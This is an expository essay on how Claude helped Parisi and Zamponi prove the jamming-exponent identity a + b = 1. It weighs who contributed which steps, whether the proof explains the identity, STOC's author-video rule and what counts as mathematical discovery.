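The paper proves a theorem about differential equations: if J and p₁ solve the two equations with the right behaviour at the ends, p₁ is positive, f lies between 0 and 1, and D = 2N, then a + b = 1. The proof meets the standard of pure mathematics, or comes close enough that a mathematician could fill in the details quickly. It uses no replicas or spheres, and it doesn't need the Fisher–KPP argument because the theorem assumes the bounds on f.

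The other statement is that jammed hard spheres in infinite dimensions have exponents with a + b = 1. The paper proves this too by the standards of theoretical physics. Physicists accept a replica solution that numerical work supports, and within that framework the derivation is exact and has no important gaps. A mathematician would call the result conditional, because it depends on a solution that nobody has rigorously constructed. Zamponi told Physics World that the infinite-dimensional theory is mathematically rigorous. That is fair as a comparison with Wyart's theory, but the paper is more careful and says that a fully rigorous construction is beyond its scope.

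The proof was also not the first analytic argument for the identity, but it appears to be the first that works directly from the equations for J and p₁. The earlier argument came from the perceptron, a simple model of a neural network whose jamming transition has the same exponents. Physicists had studied the perceptron beyond the transition, where it is too compressed to satisfy all its constraints. Two scaling forms meet there, and they are compatible with the known behaviour of the pressure only if a + b = 1. But that argument needs further assumptions about how the two forms join, and it left open how the identity follows from the equations that define the exponents.

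No machine-checked version of the jamming proof appears to exist. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says the main benefit of such versions is removing a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians can't check every result that new work relies on, so they tend to trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. A proof checked in Lean lets them rely on a result wherever it appeared.

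Checking the jamming proof in Lean would have a modest benefit. The calculation with f(1 − f) takes about a page, and a reader can check it by hand. Lean could confirm that calculation and, with more work, the Fisher–KPP bound, but the existence of the fullRSB solution and its scaling form would have to be assumed. A mathematician's doubts would be about these assumptions, and a computer check of the rest would not remove those doubts.

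## Who contributed what to the proof

Much of the proof predates the conversation with Claude. The two differential equations, the relation b = (1 + c)/2 and the marginal-stability condition D = 2N come from the 2014 theory, which also contained the function f in a different notation. Parisi and Zamponi list two additions in the 2026 paper: the equation that follows from the test function f(1 − f), and the Fisher–KPP argument that f stays between 0 and 1. Claude therefore contributed at most these two additions to the mathematics.

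### From numerical check to finished paper

According to Avico, the physicists returned to the unsolved problem because it was an ideal test for the new AI models. Zamponi chose Claude because its mathematical reasoning seemed slightly more advanced. People testing a model have some reason to give it few hints, although neither physicist says they deliberately held back hints.

Parisi seems to have run the crucial part of the conversation with Claude. Live Science reports that he asked Claude for the proof and sent the output to Zamponi. Zamponi read the LaTeX file on a plane and recalled that it "became immediately clear that the core idea was correct".

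The physicists asked Claude for a proof only after the numerical study, for which Claude wrote a program in C++. Zamponi told Physics World that they waited until Claude had reproduced the group's old results exactly. This let them compare Claude's work with numbers they already trusted. It also meant that the conversation contained a working formulation of the problem by the time they asked for a proof. This may have helped Claude find the proof, but nobody has shown that it did.

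Zamponi told Avico that Claude then reached a substantially correct idea "rather quickly". The physicists pointed out the inconsistencies in the first version but left Claude to correct them, so Lee's article in Gizmodo overstates the physicists' part in the repairs. Zamponi told Physics World that the errors were minor, though the argument needed several rounds of refinement and verification.

Claude also drafted the text. The two physicists checked the draft, edited it for accuracy and readability, and removed some parts they considered obscure and unnecessary for the proof. So they decided what the published argument contains, including the parts they did not devise.

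The 40 prompts include those for the numerical study, so fewer than 40 dealt with the proof. The number is also a poor measure of how much help Claude had, because one prompt may only ask it to continue while another contains the key idea. It matters more whether any prompt supplied a mathematical idea that the proof uses. The only help with the derivation that Parisi and Zamponi mention is pointing out the inconsistencies. Readers can check each prompt in the Zenodo transcript, but even a complete transcript leaves out whatever the physicists thought or tried between prompts.

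### Conflicting accounts of the guidance

In the paper, Parisi and Zamponi say that Claude worked "with minimal supervision from us". A month after the preprint, two Italian headlines gave the humans a larger role. Both appear on a page from the news aggregator Zazoom, *Giorgio Parisi risolve un rompicapo fisico decennale con l’intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

The newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano ran its story on 1 July under a headline that begins "Claude non ci sarebbe mai arrivato senza essere istruito e guidato per giorni" ("Claude would never have got there without being instructed and guided for days"). The claim is unattributed in the headline, so it may be Parisi's or an editor's. On 2 July the education news site Orizzonte Scuola used the headline "L'IA ha avuto l'idea ma io l'ho instradata" ("The AI had the idea, but I set it on the right path"). The "I" is Parisi, who, according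 to the article, had described the work in an interview with the newspaper la Repubblica.

The accounts agree that the central idea came from the AI. Orizzonte Scuola says so in its headline, and Zamponi told Physics World that the "core intuition" was the AI's. He did not say exactly what he meant, but he then described a solution much simpler than the hidden symmetry they had been looking for. In the paper, he and Parisi write that the "crucial idea" is to obtain a useful equation by choosing the right test function, so the core intuition is most likely the choice of f(1 − f).

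The accounts of the guidance also conflict less than they seem to. Parisi gave Claude the equations, had it reproduce the known numbers and only then asked for a proof. Setting a model on the right path can mean this kind of work, which could well have taken days, while the remark about minimal supervision refers to the derivation of the proof. Someone can direct a project closely and still contribute little to its central argument. Stappers played a similar part in Claude's work on Knuth's problem.

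Il Fatto Quotidiano's word "never" is harder to accept, because we can't tell from the record of a single guided conversation what would have happened without the guidance. If "instructed" includes stating the problem, the claim is true but trivial, since Claude would not have started work on a + b = 1 unprompted. If it means that Claude needed the numerical stage or the physicists' corrections, someone could test it by giving Opus 4.7 the equations and the conjecture in a fresh conversation, asking for a proof straight away, and comparing the success rate with that of conversations that begin with the numerical study. The test would need many attempts, because the model's output varies, and no web access, because the proof is now online. Parisi and Zamponi report no such comparison.

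Where the accounts differ, the paper deserves more weight than the headlines. Both physicists signed it, they wrote it soon after the events, and they published the transcript, so others can check the paper's account. Researchers also have little to gain by playing down their own part in a proof. Zamponi evidently does not credit AI with the ideas in everything he uses it for, even though he told Physics World that generative AI could matter more than the industrial revolution. His next project concerns spheres that are placed one by one at random positions and never move again. He told Live Science that AI greatly speeds up the code for it, but that he has had to provide "the vast majority of the conceptual ideas".

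The origin of the Fisher–KPP argument is less clear than that of the test function. Parisi and Zamponi do not say whether it was in Claude's first version or came later, perhaps in response to an objection. They also do not say which minor steps they refined with Sonnet 4.6, the other version of Claude. Claude is the likely source of the argument, since they state that Opus 4.7 essentially derived the proof, but Zamponi did not refer to this part specifically in his remarks to journalists.

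### Which step was decisive?

Even with a complete record of who did what, people could disagree about who made the decisive contribution, because "decisive" has at least three meanings. A step may be decisive because

- the proof fails without it (it is necessary),
- others could not have supplied it (it is scarce), or
- it makes the rest of the work routine (it is unlocking).

The table applies these tests to five contributions.

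| Contribution | Who made it | Necessary? | Scarce? | Unlocking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | the 2014 team; Parisi and Zamponi put it to Claude | yes, for the search | in 2014, but hardly by 2026 | no |
| Numerical groundwork | the 2014 team, then Claude | not for the written proof | no | no |
| Choice of test function | Claude | for this proof, but not for every proof | for the two physicists, perhaps not for mathematicians | largely |
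| Argument that K > 0 | probably Claude | yes | probably not | no |
| Checking | Parisi and Zamponi | yes, for the early version | partly | no |

Necessity does little to identify the decisive contributions, because every step is necessary in a proof without superfluous steps. This proof needs the test function and the argument that K > 0, but it also needs the condition D = 2N, which comes from the 2014 team. By this test, people and Claude both made decisive contributions.

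The test also gives an odd ranking, placing the positivity of K above the idea that Zamponi calls the core intuition, because the shorter derivation from the Fisher–KPP equation still needs K but not the test function. Most people who ask about the decisive step would not mean the one that is harder to do without.

The written proof uses no computed numbers, so a reader could follow it without knowing that a is about 0.292. But the numerical work may have been necessary for finding the proof. Without the calculations of 2013 and 2014, the team would not have noticed that a and b add up to 1, and nobody would have had a conjecture to prove. Claude repeated those calculations in 2026, but the results were less important as evidence because there was already little doubt about the identity.

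Credit for checking is also hard to assign, because a valid proof is valid even if nobody has read it. In this case, Claude's early version was not yet valid as written, so the final proof depended on the physicists' objections as well as on Claude's repairs.

Scarcity depends on who counts as "others". Parisi and Zamponi had not found the test function in twelve years, and Zamponi told Live Science that they "could not see the path forward, and Claude did". But the paper shows that they had never tried this approach. They were looking for "a deep, hidden, direct relationship" between p₁ and J, and neglected the simpler possibility, which the many cancellations made hard to see. Their failure is therefore stronger evidence that they were searching in the wrong place than that the step was beyond them.

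Zamponi also thinks that a pure mathematician who works full time on such equations might have found the solution. But probably few specialists in differential equations ever saw the conjecture, because it appeared in the ninth section of the third paper in a series on the physics of glasses. Claude may have supplied knowledge that was common in one field but had not reached another. Zamponi suggests this when he says that Claude gave him and Parisi access to mathematical training outside their usual domain.

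A specialist could probably have supplied the K > 0 argument too. Parisi and Zamponi call it the only tricky point of the proof, but they support it with standard textbooks on partial differential equations. The argument also required noticing that F obeys a Fisher–KPP equation, an observation they list as new. But a specialist who was asked whether F stays between 0 and 1 would have had good reason to look for an equation of that kind.

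Posing the problem was once the contribution that the fewest people could have made. In 2014 it required a theory of jamming in infinite dimensions and a numerical solution accurate enough to reveal the pattern. By 2026 the equations and the conjecture had long been in print, and anyone with access to Claude could have submitted them. Parisi had the idea, but it did not require abilities that others lacked. More people could check the proof than could have posed the problem in 2014, but fewer than could have submitted it in 2026. Many mathematicians could verify the algebra, but far fewer people could judge whether the equations and the marginal-stability condition correctly represent the theory of spheres.

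The test closest to the ordinary meaning of "decisive" is whether a step makes the rest routine. Suppose a capable graduate student who knows the 2014 paper gets a single hint, to multiply the equation for p₁ by f(1 − f) and integrate. The student then needs only routine algebra to reach the integrals in the known marginal-stability condition, but must still show that K is not zero.

No other contribution would be as useful to a student as a hint. The physicists already had the conjecture and its numerical values, and these had not been enough for them to find a proof. Telling the student to prove that K > 0 would be useless without an equation containing K. The Fisher–KPP equation would be a better hint, since the shorter derivation starts from it, but the student would still have to think of following the right integral through the hierarchy. Checking comes after the other work, so it cannot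 make that work routine.

By this test, choosing the test function was the decisive step, and there is good evidence that Claude chose it. But this conclusion depends on the standard of proof. A physicist who accepts the numerical evidence that f lies between 0 and 1 needs only algebra once the test function is known. Parisi and Zamponi wanted a self-contained analytic proof, and a student given the test function as a hint would still have had to do the hardest part of that proof.

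## Does the proof explain, and who understands it?

A person or a program can check every line of a proof without grasping the argument as a whole. An explanatory proof establishes that a result is true and also shows why. A reader who understands a proof can restate it in other words, adapt it to a related problem and tell where it would fail.

A person can understand part of a proof before anyone has verified it, as Zamponi did when he recognised Claude's core idea as correct before he and Parisi had finished checking the details. A program such as Lean could also verify the same algebra without anybody understanding it.

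Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) recounts. He thought that only the second kind gives scientific knowledge. In 1662 the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook, complained that a proof by contradiction forces readers to agree without showing them why the result is true. Some mathematicians deny that there is any such difference between proofs, though most people notice it in some examples.

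### Two proofs about a coin

In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (2016), the philosopher Marc Lange borrows a problem from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. A generator picks a number p between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Someone makes a coin that lands heads with probability p and tosses it 2,000 times. What is the chance of exactly 1,000 heads?

The answer is 1/2001, as it is for any other number of heads from 0 to 2,000. With n tosses, every possible number of heads has probability 1/(n + 1). This is surprising because a fair coin lands heads about half the time and almost never gives 2,000 heads in a row.

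One proof calculates the answer. For a given p, the chance of r heads is C(n, r) p^r (1 − p)^(n−r), where C(n, r) is the number of orders in which r heads can occur. Averaging over all values of p gives

C(n, r) ∫ p^r (1 − p)^(n−r) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

Each integration by parts raises the power of p by one, lowers the power of 1 − p by one and multiplies the integral by a fraction. After n − r rounds, only the integral of p^n remains, which is 1/(n + 1). The fractions multiply to 1/C(n, r), which cancels the factor C(n, r). The answer therefore doesn't depend on r, but nothing in the calculation would lead a reader to expect this. Zeitz wrote that the method "magically produced" the answer.

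The other proof ranks random numbers. The same generator picks n + 1 numbers. The first is p, and each of the others decides one toss, which is heads if that number is smaller than p. Each toss then lands heads with probability p, as the problem requires, and the number of heads is how many of the other numbers are smaller than p. Since p is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 numbers, every number of heads is equally likely.

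Both proofs are valid, but only the ranking proof makes the result unsurprising.

### Three accounts of explanation

On Lange's account, a proof explains a result if it traces what people find striking about the result to a similar feature of the problem. In the coin problem, the striking feature is the evenness of the chances, and the ranking proof derives this from an evenness in the set-up, where one generator produces all the numbers. The striking feature may also be simplicity, or the fact that very different cases all behave alike, rather than a symmetry. Lange first published the account in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014).

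The account implies that some results need no explanation. The integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4, and once someone has calculated it, there is nothing left to explain. The account also allows for striking facts that have no explanation. The decimal expansion of e begins 2.718281828, with the digits 1828 twice in a row, and mathematicians regard this as a coincidence.

Mark Steiner proposed an earlier account in 1978. In *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, Weber and Verhoeven (2002) restate his view that an explanatory proof refers to a characterising property, which distinguishes the object of the theorem from other members of its family. The proof must also make it evident that the result depends on this property. One can test this by substituting another member of the family, keeping the idea of the proof and seeing whether a different theorem results.

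The ranking proof passes the substitution test. Suppose the generator picks two numbers and p is the larger. The coin now favours heads, and counting positions as before shows that the chance of r heads is proportional to r + 1. But the calculation adapts just as well, since the integral only gains a factor of 2p, so the test does not distinguish the two proofs. Lange raises a similar objection with a proof by induction, which adapts easily to new cases but treats the first case differently from the rest. Steiner also never defined what counts as a family.

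Philip Kitcher holds that to explain is to unify. Mathematicians derive many facts by arguments that share a pattern, and for Kitcher the explanatory patterns are those in the collection that covers the most facts with the fewest and strictest patterns. Whether a proof explains then depends on what else one can prove in the same way. Lange objects that this favours brute force. Coordinates and algebra can prove a huge range of theorems in geometry, often without showing which feature of the figure matters. Similarly, the ranking trick explains the coin result even though it is far less widely useful than integration by parts.

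### What the jamming proof explains

The jamming proof resembles the coin calculation. It integrates by parts, two pairs of terms cancel, and a simple equation appears. Lange writes that readers tend to want another proof when a simple result emerges from a complicated calculation through a "fortuitous cancellation". Parisi and Zamponi had expected a deep relation between the functions p₁ and J, but they got a short calculation whose cancellations they describe as non-trivial.

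The cancellations are not fortuitous, however. For any function g, let

L g = (c/2) g″ + (b − cH) t g′ − (c²/2) J′ g′

Here L combines a spreading term with two terms that shift the function sideways. The equation for f then becomes

L f = −c f(1 − f)

and the equation for p₁, after integration by parts, becomes

∫ p₁ [L ξ + (b − a) ξ] dt = 0 for every suitable test function ξ

The same L appears in both. If ξ is built from f alone, the sideways terms in L ξ are exactly those that the equation for f replaces, so they must disappear. This happens because f and p₁ undergo the same spreading and shifting, in opposite directions along the hierarchy. Since f is built from J, the physicists' equations contain a direct relation between p₁ and J, though they do not point it out. It is perhaps not as deep as the one they were looking for.

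The shorter derivation from the Fisher–KPP equation gives the identity as b − a = c, which is easier to interpret. It means that the area under the function in the window shrinks at the same rate as the mean square displacement of the spheres. The number 1 then comes entirely from the diffusion relation 2b = 1 + c.

By Lange's standard, this derivation therefore explains the identity better than the printed proof. The printed proof has the same ingredients, but a reader has to rearrange them to see why the identity holds.

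The printed proof does better on Steiner's account. The characterising property is marginal stability, which picks out one value of c from a family of possible values. For any other c, the same calculation still works and gives the difference between a + b and 1. This shows, about as clearly as a proof can, that the result a + b = 1 depends on marginal stability.

The proof also does well on Kitcher's account, partly for the weak reason that test functions are a standard tool. A better reason is that the same equation covers the solutions for p₁ that change sign. The proof also brings Wyart's relations between forces and gaps under the fullRSB theory.

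That last unification is only partial. Parisi and Zamponi write that their result shows the equivalence of the two kinds of marginal stability, but they have not shown the converse, that a packing marginally stable in the mechanical sense must have the fullRSB structure. The proof therefore only partly explains why two such different kinds of marginal stability lead to the same exponents.

The relation a + b = 1 was not guaranteed to have an explanation. Paul Christiano conjectures in *Explaining computational phenomena* (2026) that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation, whereas Lange allows for coincidences. One apparent coincidence is that the digits 1828 occur twice in a row in e = 2.718281828459..., after which the repetition stops. For a + b = 1, the numerical evidence had already made coincidence very unlikely.

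### Who did the explaining?

Il Foglio's headline credits the mathematician with the explanation. If "explains why it works" means giving the reason for the identity, this is mostly wrong. The identity holds because marginal stability, combined with the shared behaviour of f and p₁, leaves no other possibility. Claude connected the marginal-stability condition to a + b = 1 and drafted the text that presents the connection. The physicists' editing of the explanation was valuable, but they did not have to find the reason themselves.

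The headline makes more sense if "explain" has one of its other meanings. Lange distinguishes explaining why a theorem holds from clarifying the steps of a proof and from unpacking an obscure theorem for the public. Zamponi did the last with his floating tennis balls. The two physicists also knew what the identity meant for the theory of jamming, which the equations for J and p₁ do not show, and only they could explain why they had missed the proof.

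Another, stronger defence of the headline draws on William D'Alessandro's *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*. It argues that philosophers wrongly assume that explanations in mathematics have to come from proofs, an assumption D'Alessandro calls "proof chauvinism". Wyart's 2012 thought experiment is a good example from physics of an explanation that does not prove the exact relation. A reader who wants to picture why forces and gaps are linked will learn more from it than from f(1 − f). In that sense a person did explain the result, but that person was a physicist, and the explanation came fourteen years before Claude proved the identity.

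### Thurston and the four-colour theorem

A test of explanation based only on the text of a proof may leave out too much. *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* argues that explanatory proofs are distinguished by their "cognisability", roughly how well a mind can take them in. This makes the reader part of the question, as the American mathematician William Thurston did in an essay written in 1993.

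In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston argues that mathematicians' job is to help people understand mathematics, and that they don't make progress simply by proving theorems. Thurston lists several ways to think about a derivative, including as a ratio of tiny changes, a rule for manipulating symbols, the slope of a tangent, a speed, and the best straight-line approximation to a curve. A formal definition captures what these have in common but hides most of the differences. A program can check a proof about derivatives using only the definition, without being able to switch between these ways of thinking as a person who understands derivatives can.

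Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and wrote them up in a dense style. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, although plenty of interesting questions remained. When Thurston later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes to about 1,200 people and spent years teaching the ways of thinking behind the proofs, and that field grew. The difference may have other causes, but it suggests that many correct theorems may discourage research if few people can follow them. OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts carry the same risk on a larger scale.

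In the essay, Thurston was defending his work against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used it as an example in their criticism of speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. Jaffe and Quinn replied, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that Thurston had moved the discussion away from reliability and the written record. They had a point, but Thurston also wanted careful proofs and explicitly opposed any lowering of standards. They disagreed about whether correct proofs are the goal or a means to it.

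Thurston's main example of the difference was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations, too many for a person to check by hand, and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what counts as a proof, because no mathematician could survey the whole argument and readers had to trust a machine. Thurston thought the controversy arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

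Lange gives a small example of the problem. Typing the three digits in any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator's keypad forwards and then backwards produces a number such as 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits are evenly spaced. If they are a, a + d and a + 2d, the number equals 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 33 × 37. Appel and Haken's proof is like the sixteen divisions, but with thousands of much harder cases.

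The jamming proof doesn't raise this difficulty, because it has no long list of cases and two physicists could read all of it.

### The Jacobian counterexample and Erdős problem 1196

Two other AI results from 2026 help to separate the desire for understanding from doubts about correctness. One concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. A polynomial map uses polynomials to send each point of a space to another point, and its Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can always recover the input from the output.

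On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced an AI model's counterexample. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that the map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. Mathematicians had checked it in Lean by the next morning in London. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, was still not satisfied. He said anyone could check that the example was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

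This case supports Thurston's view that the four-colour dispute was more about understanding than doubt. People who disliked Appel and Haken's proof might still have had hidden doubts about the computer's work. Nobody can have such doubts about the Jacobian example, since a reader only has to calculate one determinant and substitute three points. Mathew wanted a story, which checking can't provide. It might explain how to construct such maps, or why a constant determinant doesn't prevent a map from sending three points to the same place. Knuth provided part of such a story for Claude's routes through a grid by showing where the rule uses odd numbers and counting similar rules.

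The other result is Erdős problem 1196, which takes its number from an online list of problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as the set of primes. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) for every n in it, and conjectured that the highest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had proved a related conjecture about primitive sets but got stuck on this one.

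Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, who saw that it was special and told experts. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, then wrote a shorter proof that brings out the key insight.

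Here the division of labour in Il Foglio's headline is largely accurate. The model produced a proof, and mathematicians turned it into something their colleagues could understand and use, and saw what else it might be good for. Lichtman had long suspected that several of these problems belonged together, and thought the new method confirmed this. In Kitcher's terms, the method explains because it unifies, but noticing this took someone who knew the other problems.

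Tao said that everyone had started with the same standard moves, while the model used a formula well known in related areas. Parisi and Zamponi likewise overlooked a standard technique in the jamming problem. But Claude's draft was readable enough for them to correct and edit, so they had much less to distil than Lichtman and Tao did. How much humans have to explain depends on how well the model writes as well as on the mathematics.

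### Does Claude understand the proof?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you can regenerate the result from the idea. This test is useful because it concerns what someone can do, so people can apply it to a model without first settling whether the model has experiences.

The best evidence that Claude understood the jamming proof is that it had no existing proof to copy, as a student might copy a textbook argument without understanding it. Claude had to find a test function that fitted both equations and connect the resulting integrals to marginal stability. When the physicists pointed out inconsistencies, Claude repaired them itself, which requires keeping track of how the parts of an argument depend on one another. The paper also explains why the simple argument showing that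 f stays below 1 cannot show that it stays above 0. If Claude wrote that explanation, it could tell where one of its own methods stopped working.

A sceptic can explain much of this without assuming that Claude understood the proof. The expression f(1 − f) already appears in the equation for f, so it is one of the first things to try as a test function. A system that tries plausible expressions and keeps whatever simplifies the algebra could find the proof without understanding why the terms cancel. The inconsistencies and obscure passages in Claude's drafts also fit this explanation. Buzzard says models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding filler because they have no reputation to lose.

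Neither of these points is decisive, because mathematicians also try obvious expressions and write first drafts with mistakes and digressions. How Claude handles variations would separate the two views. Someone could ask it which other test functions produce the same cancellations and why they are less useful, have it derive the identity without a test function, or change one term in the equation for p₁ and ask which step fails first. Parisi and Zamponi, who wanted a proof and had no need to examine Claude on it, do not report asking any such questions.

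Two further objections to the idea that Claude understands the proof set the bar too high. The first is that Claude does not remember the proof in a new conversation unless someone supplies the text. A person who forgets a proof may still have understood it at the time, though memory does matter for Thurston's kind of understanding, which builds up over years and spreads through a community. The second comes from Buzzard, who thinks understanding ultimately means knowing what to ask and calls machines "abysmal" at it. The physicists did supply the question here, but many people understand proofs of conjectures they could never have posed.

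Claude probably understood a good deal of the proof during the conversation, in the practical sense of being able to restate and repair it. The evidence that it could extend the argument is weaker, because nobody seems to have asked it to. Claims about what models cannot do have also become outdated quickly. In July Buzzard thought AI could not yet produce a long, delicate proof that takes experts months to explain. By early November OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

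For Thurston, the more important question would be whether people understand these proofs. A model produced the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and Scott Aaronson reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied it with several leading specialists and with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Moshkovitz then presented the proof in two whiteboard talks and planned to repeat them in Austin.

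### STOC's video requirement

Not every author of an AI-assisted paper makes that effort, so STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for evidence that they understand their own results. *Explaining the New Policies*, by the organisers of STOC 2027, says that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding them or the reasons for studying them. The organisers worry about a flood of mediocre papers and about speakers who cannot answer basic questions.

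The 99-member programme committee voted for several experimental rules:

- All authors must be human, and STOC holds them fully responsible for the contents.
- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but they have to disclose substantial use.
- Every paper needs a video in which at least one author explains it.

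STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The presenter must be visible, and AI may help with the slides and editing but may not give the talk. The video cannot supply a missing proof or correct an error in the paper.

Sophie Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC had asked authors for videos since 2020, at first because of COVID. Those videos were meant for an audience, while the new ones remain private and help the committee judge the authors.

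The rule fits Thurston's view that a proof should leave people with a better understanding, and it tests something that Lean cannot. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper, even a correct one, for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the organisers' assurance that they mainly evaluate the paper. The rule could also count against authors who understand their work well but present it badly.

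A recorded talk is also a limited test because viewers cannot ask questions, and the organisers fear authors who cannot answer them. An author could read out a script that a model wrote. Another author might use a model to learn the proof and then explain it freely, and that person would understand it. A short live interview would distinguish the two much better, but interviewing would take a great deal of time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

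## What counts as discovery

According to Il Foglio's subheading, the jamming proof reopens the debate over what "discovery" means in mathematics. Philosophers have never agreed on a definition, but most accounts include some version of four conditions:

- The finding is new.
- It is true. Someone can announce a false result but cannot discover one.
- The finder recognises, at least roughly, what they have found.
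- Luck alone does not explain the success. A cat that walks across a keyboard and happens to type a valid proof has not discovered anything.

In a classic 1962 article on the structure of scientific discovery, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that something is there and what it is. Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 but took it first for nitrous oxide and then for ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual (phlogiston was the substance that chemists of the time believed burning things gave off). Antoine Lavoisier had recognised it as a separate gas by 1777. Kuhn thought it pointless to ask on which day someone discovered oxygen, because the two kinds of recognition came years apart and to different people. But he made an exception for things that a theory had predicted, such as the missing elements of the periodic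 table, which were much easier to recognise because chemists knew in advance what they would look like.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated discovery from justification in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery is how someone arrives at a result, by any mix of method and guesswork. The context of justification is the set of reasons that support it. One of his examples was the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it in public.

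In the jamming case, this distinction applies to the proof as well as the identity, because someone has to find a proof. The search for the test function f(1 − f) has its own context of discovery, which the Zenodo transcript partly records, and the result has its own justification, which the physicists checked. Saying only that people discovered the identity and Claude justified it would leave out the discovery of the proof. The four conditions therefore apply to the conjecture and to the proof separately.

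### The conjecture of 2014

The conjecture was true, but in 2014 the team had only numerical evidence for it. Such evidence can mislead. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, though it agrees with one to twelve decimal places. The team's calculations were precise enough to make a similar coincidence very unlikely.

Its novelty is less clear than the news stories suggest. Wyart had published the relation α = 1/(2 + θ) in 2012. Substituting α = a/b, θ = (c − a)/(b − c) and b = (1 + c)/2 turns it into

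a(1 − a) = b(1 − b)

This equation has only two solutions, a = b and a + b = 1. The first would make θ equal to −1, but θ must be positive, so a + b = 1. Wyart's relation and the identity are therefore the same statement in different variables. Wyart had already reached it using an assumption about how packings rearrange. The team discovered that a very different theory obeys the same relation, although nobody had built it into that theory.

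The team also recognised much of what it had found, since it knew that the identity would connect the two theories, though not why the identity held. The finding depended little on luck, because the team had calculated the exponents to high precision and could compare them with Wyart's published prediction. By all four conditions, people discovered the identity.

### An earlier derivation

The novelty of the proof is harder to judge, because Parisi and Zamponi had already helped to publish an analytic argument for the same relation. Franz, Parisi, Maksim Sevelev, Pierfrancesco Urbani and Zamponi (2017) studied the perceptron, a simple neural-network model with the same exponents as jammed spheres, in *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems*.

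In this model, N numbers have to satisfy M random conditions at once. A solution exists when there are few conditions, but not once their number passes a threshold. Beyond that point, the system ends up in the state that violates the conditions least. For spheres, the threshold corresponds to jamming, and the region beyond it to soft spheres squeezed until they overlap. The average violation plays the role of the pressure, p.

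The argument approaches the threshold from the unsatisfiable side, where the constraints cannot all be satisfied. It uses a quantity χ, which measures how much the system fluctuates per unit of temperature when it is very cold, and which becomes very large near the threshold. The solution there has two regimes. Configurations that lie close together follow the ordinary behaviour of an overloaded system, and those further apart follow the jamming behaviour that a, b and c describe. The separation at which one regime gives way to the other, measured by δ, shrinks to zero as the system approaches the threshold.

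Franz and colleagues worked out in two ways how χ depends on δ:

- The two regimes meet where χ P₀ √δ is about 1. Here P₀ is the density of conditions that the system only just satisfies or violates, and it grows as δ^(−a/κ). So χ grows as δ^(a/κ − 1/2).
- An exact identity makes the pressure proportional to 1/χ². The distribution of forces in the jamming regime makes it proportional to δ^((κ − 1)/κ)/χ. Both can hold only if χ grows as δ^((1 − κ)/κ).

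The two powers of δ must be equal. With the published values, both are −0.2937. Setting a/κ − 1/2 equal to (1 − κ)/κ gives

a = 1 − κ/2

Since κ = 1 + c and b = (1 + c)/2, we have b = κ/2, which is the identity a + b = 1.

The same equations fix the exponents in the perceptron and in the sphere model, so a relation between exponents that holds in one also holds in the other. The derivation of p ∝ 1/χ² also uses marginal stability, through a condition of the same form as the replicon condition in the 2026 proof.

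Franz and colleagues called their argument "an independent proof". Like the 2026 proof, it assumes that the fullRSB solution exists and has the expected scaling form at jamming. It also requires a second scaling form on the unsatisfiable side, which they checked for consistency but did not derive rigorously. The argument further requires that the two forms meet at a single crossover and that the distribution of violated conditions hardly changes beyond it.

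The 2026 proof works at jamming itself, so it needs none of the extra assumptions. In 2017 the team wrote that a proof of the relation directly from the equations for the exponents must in principle be possible and would be nice to have, and Claude found one.

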